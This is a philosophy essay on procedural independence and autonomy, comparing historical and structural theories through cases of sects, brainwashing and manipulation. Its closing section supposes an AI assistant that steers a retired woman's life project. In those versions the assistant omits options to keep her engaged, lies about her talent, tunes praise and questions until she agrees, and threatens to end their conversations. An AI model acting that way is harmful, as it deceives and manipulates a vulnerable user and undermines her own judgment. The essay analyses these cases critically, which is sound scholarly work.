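The argument fails because a desire can pass the direct test without being the person's own, or fail it and later become her own. Suppose the convert leaves the farm after seven years. She loves silent evenings, which the founder imposed to stop members from comparing doubts. Once she has better ways of examining her beliefs, she decides to keep this taste. It fails the direct test, but she has made it her own, as the lawyer did with a planted desire she came to approve of after a year of clear thinking. The convert also smokes, which she started at sixteen because she enjoyed it. Her desire to smoke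 passes the direct test, but she disowns it, like the unwilling addict. Whether she endorses a desire reflects whether she has since adopted or disowned it, which its origin doesn't settle.

The objection is harder to answer when a critic grants that endorsement does something but questions why a person's attitudes to her desires should have authority over those desires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Thalberg's complaint that hierarchical theories give higher versions of the self an unjustified priority. It also reports Marilyn Friedman's 1986 objection that assuming an uncaused "true self" at the top of a pyramid begs the question.

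In the convert's third year on the farm, she longs to telephone her sister, whom the sect has forbidden her to contact. She regards the longing as weakness and approves of resisting it. Frankfurt's test implies that her longing is alien and her resistance is her own, though the longing may be one of the few attitudes that the sect did not give her. Under Dworkin's condition, the resistance does not count as her own, because her approval of it is not independent. But the condition does not make the longing her own either, because she doesn't endorse it.

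The convert could instead resolve the conflict by changing her standards. She might conclude that a rule against calling her sister is a bad one. *It's Easy Being Free* makes this point about theories like Frankfurt's. A person whose second-order volitions conflict with her first-order ones may revise either, and changing the second-order ones could be the more rational choice.

Friedman instead proposes integrating desires of different orders, so that none has authority merely because of its level. Whittingham, in a philosophy thesis at University College London, likewise proposes a "horizontal" account in place of a hierarchical one. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* departs further from Dworkin and argues that no procedure of rational reflection confers autonomy. It holds that autonomous actions come from a person's substantive commitments, and that caring about things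 connects her passing desires to her values.

Integration gives a better account of the convert's third year. It lets us treat her longing for her sister as a sign that something is unresolved, without assuming that her standards should override it. It also removes the hierarchy of approvals that made the regress possible. But if the longing fades over the next ten years, her desires and standards will fit together perfectly and she will care deeply about the sect. She will then meet an integration test, and probably the test of care as well, because the sect will have finished shaping her. An integration theory therefore still needs to account for how her desires and standards came to fit together.

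Integration may also demand too much. Edwina Barvosa-Carter argues that people of mixed race who inherit conflicting values and traditions can't avoid ambivalence in many of their decisions, and Marina Oshana makes a similar point about life in a racist society. They were criticising Frankfurt's ideal of a wholehearted person, but the same problem arises for any theory that makes harmony a condition of autonomy. A woman torn between two cultures may govern herself well by honouring each in different parts of her life. It seems best to treat integration as evidence about whether someone's endorsements are sound, and keep procedural independence as a separate requirement.

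### Garnett's alternative

Michael Garnett would give up the search for the part of a person that has authority over the rest. In *Taking the Self Out of Self-Rule* (2011), he argues that the word "self-rule" has misled philosophers. A self-adhesive envelope sticks to itself without containing a self that does the sticking, and "self-rule" likewise gives us no reason to think that a person's authentic part must rule the others. He proposes that a person rules herself if no other agent rules her. In *The Autonomous Life*, he develops this into the view that she is autonomous to the extent that it is hard for others to subject her to their wills. On this view, an easily manipulated person is not autonomous even if, by luck, nobody manipulates her.

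Garnett explains what makes another person's will foreign by asking how the person being influenced would respond if they knew what the other was trying to do and how. A smoker who hires a hypnotist to help him quit welcomes her intention, so her will is not foreign to him. If she also plants a desire to buy her book, her will is foreign to him. The test depends on what the person thinks of the influence and does not require them to endorse the resulting desire.

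A manipulator might train his victim to welcome the manipulation. Garnett therefore adds that the victim's acceptance counts only if it does not result from earlier subjection to a foreign will. He admits that this can look viciously circular but says it is merely recursive, meaning that we apply the same test again to an earlier influence. Because nobody has acted infinitely many times, the chain must end, either in an attitude that nobody intentionally shaped or in an influence that the victim would not have accepted.

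Suppose the people who invited the convert to supper already planned to separate her from her friends and have her on the farm by spring. Had she known this at nineteen, she would have gone home. Their will was foreign to her then, and her later gratitude doesn't change that, because the sect produced it. Garnett's 2015 version of the test requires that a person be able to understand the intention behind an influence, and her daughter could not have understood the sect's intention when its teaching began. A different recruit who came to the sect knowing everything about its plans and asked to be remade would not be subject to a foreign will in converting. But if the pride test then left her unable to resist the founder's wishes, she would have little autonomy afterwards, even if he never took advantage of this. Garnett accepts that people can autonomously choose lives in which they will be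 less autonomous.

Ordinary parents also shape children who can't yet consent. Garnett concedes that children are subject to foreign wills, but thinks this is justified when it is in their interests. He explains why they don't remain equally subject as adults by treating subjection as a matter of degree. It depends on how strongly the person would reject the influencer's intention, how much more likely the influence makes the intended result, and how specific that result is. The sect wants the daughter to believe one set of doctrines for ever, and the pride test makes it almost certain that she will. A teacher who wants a pupil to believe whatever turns out to be true, and who trains her to revise what she has learned, subjects her to a foreign will far less.

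Garnett's proposal does fairly well against the four arguments. It does not require endless approvals or a self-chosen starting point, and it defines foreign wills in terms of intentions and acceptance, without using the word "autonomy". It also allows that a woman who has learned always to put men's needs first may have values that are authentically hers and still lack self-rule. This is a natural description of the convert too. After ten years her faith may be the centre of her character, and it would be a stretch to call it alien to her, but the sect still runs her life.

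Weimer objected that Garnett relies on the kind of inner ruler he claims to reject, because he gives a person's own endorsements a special power to authorise influences. Garnett (2014), in *Autonomy as Social Independence*, replied that he needs only the ordinary sense in which an attitude belongs to one person and not another. If Jane is drunk and Betty hides the car keys from her, and Jane is furious about it, then Jane is subject to Betty's will at that moment, even if she would approve when sober. We don't have to decide which Jane is the authentic one. This reply seems to succeed.

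Garnett's proposal has a different weakness as a replacement for Dworkin's condition. If an illness makes a cautious man reckless, no other agent has interfered with him, so Garnett would not count the change as a loss of self-rule unless it made him easier to control. Garnett accepts that even a profoundly irrational person can lead an autonomous life if others protect her and support her in pursuing her own ends. He says he is describing the good of directing one's own life, not the kind of autonomy that makes consent valid. But Dworkin's condition also has to help with consent, since we want to know whether a patient who refuses an operation speaks for himself.

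Garnett's test also requires that someone intend the result, so it would miss a custom that nobody designed, such as the faculty's practice of announcing votes before the ballot. It can still give a non-circular account of cases where one person deliberately shapes another's standards. To apply it to the convert, we have to find out what she was like on the evening of the supper and what she would have said if her hosts had told her their plans.

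## Attempts to repair the condition by looking at personal history

A historical condition is a requirement on how a desire or endorsement came about, not on the person's present state of mind. Procedural independence is one, but Dworkin explained it mainly through examples of bad histories. Since the 1990s, other philosophers have tried to replace the examples with a test. John Christman asks whether a person would object to the way she acquired her desire. Alfred Mele asks whether the process bypassed her ability to control her own mind, and Ben Colburn asks whether the influence could work if she knew about it. In principle, anyone can apply these tests to a new case without first deciding whether the person is autonomous.

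### Christman's 1991 conditions

Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) starts from the idea that political freedom matters because the desires people are free to act on are their own. Like Frankfurt, Christman accepts that nobody is self-made. But he asks what a person thinks, or would think, of the process that gave her a desire, where Frankfurt asked what she thinks of the desire itself.

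Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the resulting conditions. Slightly simplified, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. she did not resist its development when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
2. her lack of resistance was not, or would not have been, due to factors that inhibit self-reflection;
3. the self-reflection involved is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

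The words "or would not have" matter because people seldom watch their own tastes form. The musicians' daughter may never have noticed that she was becoming attached to music, but she passes if she would not have resisted if she had. The requirement about inhibited reflection excludes the case of the thorough hypnotist, whose victim fails to resist only because he has put her in a trance. The conditions also handle the case of the lawyer whose friend secretly bought her sculptures. Nothing was wrong with her reasoning, but if attending to the process includes finding out who the buyer was, she would have resisted. There is no regress of approvals, since a person can pass by not resisting, without ever having approved of anything.

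The problem of a person's first standards is harder to avoid. A three-year-old who is learning to share usually resists, and would resist more if she understood what her parents were doing. If she grows up generous, the conditions seem to imply that her generosity is not her own. Christman could reply that small children are not yet capable of minimally rational reflection. But then the conditions don't settle whether what people learn at that age is their own, and people use what they learned then to accept or resist all later influences.

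Mele's main objection concerns desires that a person willingly develops and later rejects. In his example, an addiction specialist called Alice decides, after careful thought, to make herself a heroin addict so that she can study the experience at first hand. She later concludes that the experiment is more dangerous than she had realised, but she cannot get rid of the craving. Because she worked to develop it, the craving is her own under Christman's 1991 conditions, and will remain so however much she comes to hate it. Christman told Mele in correspondence that he also wanted to require minimal rationality in the present. That requirement doesn't solve the problem, because Alice's judgment that she should stop is rational.

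In the same article, Mele also proposed that a person autonomously possesses a desire only if she can shed it or does not rationally judge it best to do so. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, thinks she must also be able to notice when a desire needs reconsidering. He imagines another addict who has the willpower and access to treatment she would need to quit, but whose craving keeps her from ever asking whether she should. On Weimer's view, inflexibility alone does not rule out autonomy. Martin Luther reportedly said he could do nothing but defy the Church, and his convictions may still have been his own. We would begin to doubt this if he had been unable to take in reliable evidence that a rebellious translator had inserted the biblical passages he relied on.

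The convert fails Weimer's requirement, because the pride test would stop her from taking the founder's letters seriously. The requirement concerns only her present abilities, so we can use it to find a fault in her endorsement without asking how she came to join. But Weimer offers it as an addition to a historical theory, since he thinks some victims of mind control have the same abilities as everyone else.

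### Christman's 2009 conditions

In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), his reply to Mele, Christman accepted that his focus on desires had been too narrow and extended his account to values, character traits and other states of mind. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he changed the imagined objection from one made when an attitude developed to one made in the present. Quante (2012) quotes the five conditions of this later version, which apply to a person's basic values and commitments, in *Autonomous by default*.

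Two of the conditions concern competence. Suppose the musicians' daughter is committed to a life in music. She must be able to form effective intentions based on that commitment, which takes social, bodily and emotional skills as well as intellectual ones. If stage fright makes her unable even to plan a concert, she does not meet this condition, however sincerely she loves music. She must also have a general capacity to reflect critically on the commitment and on her other basic motives.

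The remaining three concern authenticity and describe hypothetical reflection. We imagine her thinking about her commitment at length and in a variety of conditions, so that neither a triumphant concert nor a cruel review settles the matter. She has an adequate description of the commitment's history, which might include her parents' habit of changing the subject whenever she mentioned medicine, and nothing distorts her reflection. She passes if this reflection would not alienate her from the commitment. Christman defines alienation as feeling and judging that the commitment has no place in an acceptable story of her life, given who she has been over time. Because he requires both feeling and judgment, a flash of resentment towards her parents would not disqualify her.

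Christman adopted alienation as his test because "identification" is ambiguous. It can mean mere acknowledgement, which is too weak a requirement, or wholehearted approval, which is too strong. He holds that everyone has some inner conflicts and that it may even be healthy to accept them with a certain irony. A short-tempered man who disapproves of his temper can therefore pass the test, unless he feels constrained by it and firmly wants to repudiate it. This improves on Dworkin's original formula, which required approval.

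Quante doubts that the change achieves much. Christman sometimes describes disqualifying alienation as so deep that the person cannot present "a minimally settled sense of herself" to others. Very few people are in that state, so Quante thinks the condition is too weak on that description. If milder alienation also disqualifies people, the condition becomes as demanding as the one it replaced. Quante thinks the relevant cases lie between wholehearted approval and total rejection, and that Christman gives no criterion for them. He adds that judging oneself critically is an exercise of autonomy. A woman who examines her ambition and condemns it is governing herself in doing so, but deep alienation can take away her autonomy through its effect on her power to act.

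His most damaging question is whose standards guide the imagined reflection. If they are the person's own, someone who got her standards from the sect will find nothing wrong with it. If they are general standards that any sensible person would accept, the test is no longer about her in particular, though Christman wanted it to respect individual biography. His account therefore avoids the circularity charge but still faces the problem of inherited standards.

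Quante would give up the search for a full set of conditions. He thinks we should presume that adults are autonomous unless someone gives sufficient reason to doubt it in a particular case, because nobody can list every possible threat to autonomy in advance. Doctors treat adult patients in roughly this way. The policy is reasonable, and it explains why vagueness need not stop us from making judgments. But we still have to decide what counts as a sufficient reason. The convert's parents would say that the pride test is one, and the founder would disagree.

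### Mele's account and the case of Ann and Beth

Weimer also objects that the imagined reflection in the 2009 version depends on the person's present state of mind, so someone who changes that state thoroughly enough can decide how the reflection turns out. Mele's best-known case, which Cyr adapts in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, shows how this can happen.

Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Beth values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over years of critical reflection, and is confident that long days in the office would ruin the life she has made. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. Without telling either of them, he hires psychologists to work out what makes Ann so productive, and brainwashers who instil Ann's hierarchy of values in Beth and erase all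 competing values. Beth is now Ann's psychological twin in the relevant respects. She stays in the office into the evening to review a manuscript for a journal, which she would not have done before.

Christman's 1991 conditions give the expected verdict, since the old Beth would have fought the process if she had known about it. It is harder to get that verdict from the 2009 version. If we tell the new Beth everything, she will judge the story by Ann's values and may be grateful to the dean for rescuing her from a life of hobbies. Christman could say that the brainwashing distorts her reflection. But she reflects exactly as Ann does, and nobody thinks Ann's reflection is distorted. They differ only in how they came to reflect that way.

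In his book *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele made that difference part of his theory. According to Weimer, he holds that a person does not authentically possess a value if she is compelled to have it, meaning that she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life and, as a result, is practically unable to shed it. These include the capacities to rationally assess and revise her values, and to identify with values after informed reflection. She is practically unable to shed a value if her psychology prevents her from bringing about the conditions that would free her from it, and those conditions won't arise on their own. Beth's devotion to work is compelled in this sense if the brainwashing was effective. Ann may be equally unable to slow down, but her values are not compelled if she developed them by exercising her own judgment.

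Mele makes an exception for bypassing that the person arranged herself. A smoker who pays a hypnotist to make cigarettes disgust him can count the disgust as his own. Mele also exempts a value if the person has, or once had, other attitudes that would support her identifying with it, unless those attitudes are themselves unsheddable products of bypassing that she did not arrange. So if the hypnotised lawyer had always longed to work with her hands, her new wish to sculpt would not be compelled. Mele says only that compulsion is one way for an attitude to fail to be autonomous, so her wish might still fail in another way.

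The illness that made a cautious man reckless poses no special difficulty for Mele. The recklessness arose in a way that bypassed the man's control, so if he can't shed it, it is not authentically his. Mele's account also offers a reply to Pereboom's series of cases, because the neuroscientists' device bypasses Plum's judgment, whereas parents increasingly have to work through a child's judgment as she grows up.

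The account also answers part of the starting-point problem, because it does not require anyone to have chosen her first values. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, explains why he prefers a negative condition of this kind for blame and credit. A positive historical condition would require a person to have already acted in some way before she could be responsible for anything, so nobody could be responsible for her first action. Mele imagines Athena, who comes into existence by magic as an adult with beliefs and values, and can drop any of her values at will. He doesn't claim that she is possible, but if she is, she seems capable of being responsible for what she does in her first moment, though she has no past. A condition that only forbids certain kinds of past allows for this.

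Early training is still a problem for Mele's account because, as Killmister objected, it counts against the respect for reasons that Julie's parents gave her. A defender of Mele might reply that nobody can bypass capacities that a small child does not have. That would save Julie, but it would also imply that the sect bypassed nothing when it began to teach the convert's infant daughter, and that her faith is therefore not compelled. Mele can't accept this reply, because he treats the child whose parents terrified her with hell as a victim. He needs a way to distinguish her from Julie, and the obvious one is that Julie's training equips her to revise her other values, while the terrified child's training prevents this. This brings back Dworkin's distinction between promoting and subverting critical reflection.

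*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* calls theories like Mele's "bypassing views". They handle drastic interference better than the everyday kind. When Irving makes Tonya feel guilty about her own plan, he works through her conscience, and she could get over the guilt in a week, so her new disapproval of the plan is not compelled. If it is still not independent, we need another theory to explain why.

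### Colburn's hidden-influence test and adaptive preferences

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, develops his test by asking what is wrong with adaptive preferences, which he thinks people form unconsciously. The social theorist Jon Elster made the subject well known with *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes, declares them sour and stops wanting them. Elster thought that such preferences are not autonomous, but that people can sensibly plan their characters by shaping their wants to fit what is possible. A runner with a ruined knee who sets out to acquire a taste for chess is doing this, and it does not seem to threaten her autonomy.

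Both the fox and the runner change their preferences because of limits on what they can do, so Elster needed a principle to distinguish them. Colburn finds several suggestions in his work and rejects each one. Elster describes the fox's change of mind as purely causal, but the runner's plan has causes too. The fox is unaware of what he is doing, but people rarely choose consciously to want food or sleep, and those wants are not suspect. Elster also says that the fox's drives shape his preferences, whereas a character planner is guided by preferences about her own preferences. Colburn answers with an example from Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband wishes she had no disobedient desires, which leads her to unconsciously suppress her reluctance to wash the dishes. A preference about her preferences has shaped her desires, but she seems no more autonomous as a result.

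Elster had no separate definition of autonomy, because he treated it as whatever remains after we remove desires with bad origins. Colburn points out that this is circular, since we can't use a notion of autonomy defined by excluding bad origins to explain why those origins are bad.

Colburn's own answer is that adaptive preferences depend on covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains her preference. Such an influence undermines her autonomy because it reduces the extent to which she has decided on her preferences for herself. Happening to be unaware is not enough. A man may not know that he wants his lunch because his blood sugar is low, but he could find out and want it just as much. The fox could hardly go on thinking that the grapes were sour if he admitted that he had turned against them because he could not reach them. The runner has known all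 along why she took up chess, and knowing this has not lessened her new enthusiasm.

Colburn's test, unlike the definition of manipulation as hidden influence, covers the teenager whose friends openly press him to smoke. He might not be able to go on admiring smokers if he recognised that he admires them only because he is afraid of losing his friends. The test picks out this explanation, even though the pressure itself was obvious.

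The test also helps somewhat with cases where Dworkin's condition seemed vague. The man who has seen hundreds of adverts for the same watch can ask whether he would still regard it as a sign of ambition if he fully accepted that repetition had produced this opinion. There is no need to settle how many adverts are too many, since ten might produce the opinion in him and a thousand might not produce it in his neighbour. In the case of the contented wife, the test can show that her preference is defective even if nobody is to blame, and it requires no view about how wives should live. Her contentment is an adaptive preference if she came to think little of other lives only because they were closed to her and would lose that opinion on admitting this, but not if she could admit it and still prefer her life. The same reasoning applies to the daughter in the family shop.

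Colburn's account is less open to the charge of circularity than Christman's or Mele's, because we can explain what it means for an influence to depend on concealment without mentioning autonomy. But the test is harder to apply. To find out whether someone's preference would survive the truth, we may have to tell her the truth and see what happens, and people are good at finding new reasons for what they already want. The shop daughter might accept the explanation and then tell herself that she had never much liked travelling.

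### A hated training, a lost capacity and a secret plan

The theories lead to different conclusions about cases that combine a good outcome with a bad process, or a bad process with a contented victim. For example, a pianist's father locked her in the music room every afternoon until she had practised for three hours, and she fought him for years. At thirty she loves playing and would not give it up, but she has not forgiven him.

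Her love of playing seems to fail Christman's 1991 conditions because she resisted the process that led to it. He could reply that she resisted only the practising, and not the love that came later. But suppose she says she would have resisted that too, had she understood what the locked door was for. It would be strange to conclude that her music is not her own, when she has thought about it for years and knows exactly what her father did. Christman's 2009 version does better because it lets someone object to an influence without objecting to its result. She can accept the music as part of her life story while condemning the way she acquired it. Mele can agree that the music is her own, because her own ear and judgment helped the love to grow. Colburn can agree too, because her love of playing does not depend on hiding anything from her.

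The convert's daughter has never known anything but the pride test. She can't object to the sect's influence because it took away her means of objecting before she could use them. Both of Christman's versions can exclude her faith, but only through their clauses about inhibited or distorted reflection, because she has no complaint about her past. The verdict then depends on what counts as a distortion, and the founder thinks that doubt is the distortion. Mele's account excludes her faith if we agree that training can bypass the modest capacities of an infant.

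Colburn's test has the most trouble with the daughter. The sect has no need to hide its methods from her, because she can't use the information. The founder could print a pamphlet explaining that members keep their faith because the pride test removes their doubts, and she could read it, accept every word, and thank him for the pride test. Her faith would then not depend on an influence that must stay hidden. Colburn could reply that she still hasn't decided on her faith for herself, which is his underlying reason for objecting to covert influence. That seems right, but it means that a sufficiently thorough influence can prevent people from deciding for themselves without being concealed.

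Suppose next that two parents decide before their son is born that he will love the natural world. They rent a cottage beside a marsh each summer, invite an uncle who watches birds, and leave binoculars where the boy will find them. They agree never to praise his interest, so that he won't suspect their plan. At thirty, he is an ornithologist, and he finds the notebook in which they planned all this.

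He might well have dropped birds if he had discovered the plan at fourteen, because fourteen-year-olds don't like to be managed. His love of birds would then fail the 1991 conditions, unless we dismiss adolescent contrariness as less than minimally rational. Under the 2009 conditions, we ask what he would think now, over time and in different moods. He may be annoyed for a week and then amused, but he is unlikely to want to repudiate his life's interest. Mele can also accept his love of birds, because nobody bypassed the boy's judgment when he watched the birds and found them interesting for himself.

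Colburn's answer depends on when the influence must stay hidden. The plan had to be secret when the boy was fourteen, but not now that he is thirty. If the test applies to how a preference first formed, his love of birds fails it, and so do many preferences shaped by tactful parenting. It seems better to apply the test to whatever sustains the preference now. On that reading, his interest was not fully independent at fourteen but became so later, much as the lawyer later made a planted desire her own.

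### Frankfurt's view that present structure is enough

Some philosophers think all these theories are wrong to consider personal history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* distinguishes externalist theories of free will and responsibility, on which a person's causal history can matter, from internalist ones, on which only features of the person herself matter. In passages that Mele quotes in his 2025 article, Frankfurt, the best-known internalist, writes that if someone acts on a desire that he is wholeheartedly behind, "it really does not matter how he got that way", provided that his desires and attitudes are relatively well integrated with the rest of his mind.

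Frankfurt is writing about moral responsibility here, and his view implies that Beth is as responsible as Ann for staying late at the office. The same reasoning applied to autonomy implies that her devotion to work is as much her own as Ann's is. The proviso does not change this, because the brainwashers erased whatever would have clashed with her new values. If they had left her old love of long walks and dinners in place, she might have been torn, and Frankfurt could have denied that she was wholehearted. His theory therefore implies that a clumsy brainwashing threatens her autonomy more than a perfect one. Historical theorists find this hard to believe, and it is probably their best argument.

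Those who want to keep Frankfurt's approach without this result have tried to find something wrong with Beth's present state. David Shoemaker suggests that victims of mind control can't critically examine and change what others have implanted in them. Weimer replies that the manipulators need not damage this ability. They can place the new values at the centre of a person's identity, so that she uses them to examine everything else and rarely examines them. Most people treat their deepest values the same way. A review of Mele's later book *Manipulated Agents* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests instead that Frankfurt could say a manipulated person does not really identify with her new motives because she is not herself. That would give the expected verdict on Beth, but only by making history part of what identification means, which Frankfurt set out to avoid.

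Cyr defends Frankfurt's verdict by appealing to luck. Nobody chooses the character she starts with, but Cyr argues that people can still be responsible for the first things they do, unless nobody is ever responsible for anything. He sees no relevant difference between a young person acting on a character she got by luck, good or bad, and Beth on the evening after her brainwashing, so he concludes that Beth can be responsible too. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* also defends the internalist side, arguing that how people acquire their values is largely irrelevant to whether they are to blame for what they do.

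Cyr agrees with Frankfurt only in part. He holds that luck reduces a person's control, so Beth is responsible for reviewing the manuscript, but less so than Ann, who had some part in shaping her own values. Similarly, he thinks a despicable man who has a sudden religious conversion and immediately does something good deserves some credit, but less than someone who worked to become kind. Beth could become as responsible as Ann if she had time to reflect on her new values, revise them, and endorse what remained. Killmister's view that autonomy comes in degrees similarly allows that Beth's devotion to work is her own to some degree. This is more believable than saying either that nothing has happened to her or that her new values can never be hers.

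Mele could reply to the argument from luck that, unlike a young person, Beth already had values she had worked out for herself, and the dean destroyed them. This difference is real and explains why her case is so disturbing. But the reply does not cover the convert's daughter, who had no such values for the sect to destroy. Anyone who condemns what happened to Beth because of what she lost needs a separate reason to condemn what happened to the girl.

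The two sides also disagree about what to do for Beth. Suppose she learns the truth after ten years, does not want to change, and refuses the brainwashers' offer to restore her old values. On Mele's account, they could restore those values by force and the result would not be compelled, because attitudes she once held on reflection would support it. On Frankfurt's account, she is already wholeheartedly behind the life she has, so his followers can defend her refusal on the ground that her values are authentically her own. Mele would need a different defense. He could still say that forcing her would be wrong, since who owns a value and who may interfere with it are separate questions.

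## Which kinds of AI guidance would violate the condition

Philosophers built their tests of independence around hypnotists, brainwashers and parents. An AI assistant is a different kind of influence because it can talk to one person every evening for years and fit each reply to what she just said. It may affect what she aims at, how she judges her aims, or both. "AI guidance" here means any such influence, intended or not.

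Joan is fifty-six and worked in payroll until her employer automated the department. She has enough to live on but doesn't know what to do with her time, so she asks an AI assistant to help her find a life project to care about for the next twenty years. Eight months later, she is writing a history of the canal that runs through her town. She wants to write it and approves of wanting to. Whether her endorsement is independent depends on how her conversations with the assistant went.

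### Honest advice and silent omissions

Suppose first that the assistant asks Joan what she gave up when she took the payroll job, then suggests six projects with reasons for and against each. It tells her that progress on the cello will be slow, that hospice volunteering needs a fixed day every week, and that the county archive holds the canal company's letters, which nobody has worked through. She visits the archive, likes it and chooses the canal project.

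Her endorsement passes every test. The assistant gave her more to think with, which counts in its favour under Dworkin's faculties test. It used true information and reasons, so the conclusion is hers under his responsibility test. She already knows the history of her choice and doesn't want to disown it, which satisfies Christman's test. Her judgment wasn't bypassed, which satisfies Mele's, and her approval doesn't depend on anything that has to stay hidden from her, which satisfies Colburn's. Dworkin's alienation test has no independent result in any version of the case because he never explained what makes a process alien, so in practice its result matches that of whichever other test we trust.

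Joan would never have thought of the canal on her own, but that does not make the choice less hers. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues that a question can lead someone to change her judgment by her own standards, whoever asks it. A student may believe that looking at a watch always gives her knowledge of the time. When a philosopher asks about a stopped watch that happens to show the right time, she changes her mind, and her new view is her own. Koralus also thinks that people who refuse help may lose the ability to act effectively when they face more options than they can weigh.

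In a second version, the assistant never mentions the hospice. Everything it tells Joan is true, and any list has to leave something out. If it omitted the hospice because she had said that sickrooms make her faint, she has no complaint. But suppose the system favours projects that people pursue by talking to it, and it left out the hospice because she might have come to want that instead. Dworkin gave withholding relevant information as an example of improper influence.

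The omission does less damage to Joan's endorsement than this suggests. She approves of the canal because she judges it worth her time, and she can be right about that without having heard of the hospice. The omission does undermine her belief that she chose from a fair range. She would probably be annoyed to learn of it and carry on, which is enough to pass Christman's test. Her endorsement also passes Mele's test, because she judged the options she had and could drop the canal tomorrow. Colburn's test depends on why she chose it. If the letters fascinated her, learning about the omission changes nothing, but if she settled for the canal as the least dull item, her preference may not survive learning that someone had trimmed the list.

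A personalised omission is also harder to notice than a public one. If the library gave everyone the same leaflet, a neighbour might remark that the hospice wasn't on it. Koralus points out that when people each see something different, they lose the shared experience they need to criticise an influence together. Even if Joan and her neighbour compared their lists, they might conclude only that the assistant had allowed for their different tastes.

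### A lie about talent

In the third version, Joan sends the assistant two sample pages. The assistant judges them ordinary but tells her that she has a rare gift for narrative history. She gives up the idea of the cello and commits to the canal.

The responsibility test and Colburn's test both count against this endorsement. Joan could not go on believing in her gift if she knew that the assistant had made it up. The faculties test counts against the lie only if good reflection requires true information. Christman's two versions may give different results. Joan fails his 1991 conditions because she would have resisted the lie if she had known about it. But if she finds out after three happy years in the archive, she may be hurt without wanting to give up the canal, and then she meets his 2009 conditions. On Mele's account, none of her values is compelled, because she can still change her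 mind.

How much the lie matters depends on what Joan approves of. If she wants to write a book that strangers will enjoy, her endorsement depends on the invented talent. If she wants quiet mornings with old letters, it mostly doesn't. Either way, she could correct the false impression by asking the local history society for an honest opinion.

### Praise and questions that change until she agrees

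The assistant in the fourth version tells no lies. Over many evenings, it varies its replies and keeps using whatever moves Joan towards a firm yes. She brightens when it asks what she would regret leaving undone, and goes quiet when it asks how she would like February in an unheated reading room. So it keeps asking about regret and stops mentioning February. It praises her curiosity on the days when she mentions the canal. In the ninth week she says that this is what she wants, and the assistant stops asking questions.

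Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, describe this kind of harm in AI systems that talk to people in a caring, personal way. Each reply may be fluent, warm and suitable, but the replies do damage as a sequence. One of their examples is a pattern of validation that teaches a user to see disagreement as a failure of care. Similarly, a reviewer who read any one of Joan's conversations on its own would find nothing to correct.

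Guidance that only asks questions can still violate the condition. Koralus gives the example of someone in a hurry who would normally order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. The delivery service asks whether she has seen what is most popular today, and she orders that for fear of missing out, a reason she would reject if she stopped to think. The service told her nothing false and only raised a question. In his view, an outside question leaves a judgment her own if it helps her reach a view she would keep after considering the other questions that matter. For Joan, the question of February is one of those, and the assistant steered her away from it.

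Colburn suggests also comparing the person's explanation of a commitment with an observer's. Normally the observer's explanation includes the person's own reasons. A man says that he plays the harp because it is worth playing well, and his friends say the same. When the influence is covert, the observer's explanation leaves the person's reasons out. Joan would say that she chose the canal because the letters fascinate her. An engineer who had read the logs might say that she approves because the assistant tried forty approaches and kept the ones that worked. If the same approaches would have persuaded her to take up beekeeping, the engineer doesn't need to mention the letters, and her endorsement is not independent. But if the assistant tried equally hard with beekeeping and failed, her own judgment partly explains her endorsement.

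The other tests are less decisive. The result of the faculties test depends on whether Joan has stopped asking herself about February or the assistant merely failed to raise it. The responsibility test counts against her endorsement, since the process would have gone on until she gave it. On Mele's account, again, nothing was compelled. Christman's requirement that we imagine her reflecting in a variety of conditions is useful because she has thought about the canal almost entirely with the assistant. If a long walk with her sceptical brother would turn her against it, she fails Christman's test.

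### A threat to end the conversations

By winter, Joan, who lives alone, talks to the assistant every evening. In the fifth version, when she mentions giving up the canal, the assistant tells her that it will end these conversations if she does.

If she goes to the archive resenting the threat, her standards remain as independent as before. Her procedural independence is in question only if she comes to approve of the project. Like the daughter in the family shop, she may have come to like the work, or she may have stopped thinking about alternatives, in her case because silent evenings frighten her. Colburn's test excludes the second kind of approval if she would stop approving once she admitted the fear. Christman's 1991 conditions exclude it if she resisted the pressure, and the faculties test excludes it if fear now stops her from questioning the project.

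The assistant could achieve the same effect without a threat, by being slightly less warm whenever Joan wavers. Xu and colleagues describe systems that gradually become a person's only confidant, so that human company starts to seem like an effort. The more this has happened to Joan, the more a slight loss of warmth would hurt her. The paper also cites evidence that companion systems have helped isolated people, and argues that withdrawing recognition from someone in distress can do harm, so it doesn't conclude that AI systems should be cold to everyone. The problem for Joan is that the assistant's warmth depends on what she decides. An assistant that was equally friendly whether she kept the canal or dropped it would give her no reason to hide her doubts.

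### Changing her values at her own request

In the sixth version, Joan notices that she can't enjoy anything she isn't paid for. She learned from thirty years in payroll to value an hour by what someone will pay for it, and she wants to care less about that. Open argument hasn't worked, so she asks the assistant to use subtler methods without announcing them. A year later, she values the canal for its own sake.

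Colburn considers almost exactly this case in a note. Someone who has failed to reshape her character openly might ask a master of covert preference change to do it. She chooses the covert methods openly, so this can still be character planning, like the injured runner's plan to enjoy chess. Colburn thinks such planning can, but need not, support autonomy if she would favour on reflection the kind of character she is aiming at. Mele's exemption for bypassing that a person arranges herself leads to the same verdict, and Dworkin could compare Joan to Ulysses, who used other people to carry out his own decision.

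Joan's consent covers only what she asked for, which was to care less about pay. She did not ask to love the canal or to trust the assistant more. If the assistant also brought about these changes, they are like the desire that the smoker's hypnotist planted to make him buy her book. A vague request makes this limit hard to apply. "Use whatever works" could seem to authorise almost anything, including methods that would leave Joan unable to think clearly about money. Under the faculties test, those methods would be subversion even though she asked for help.

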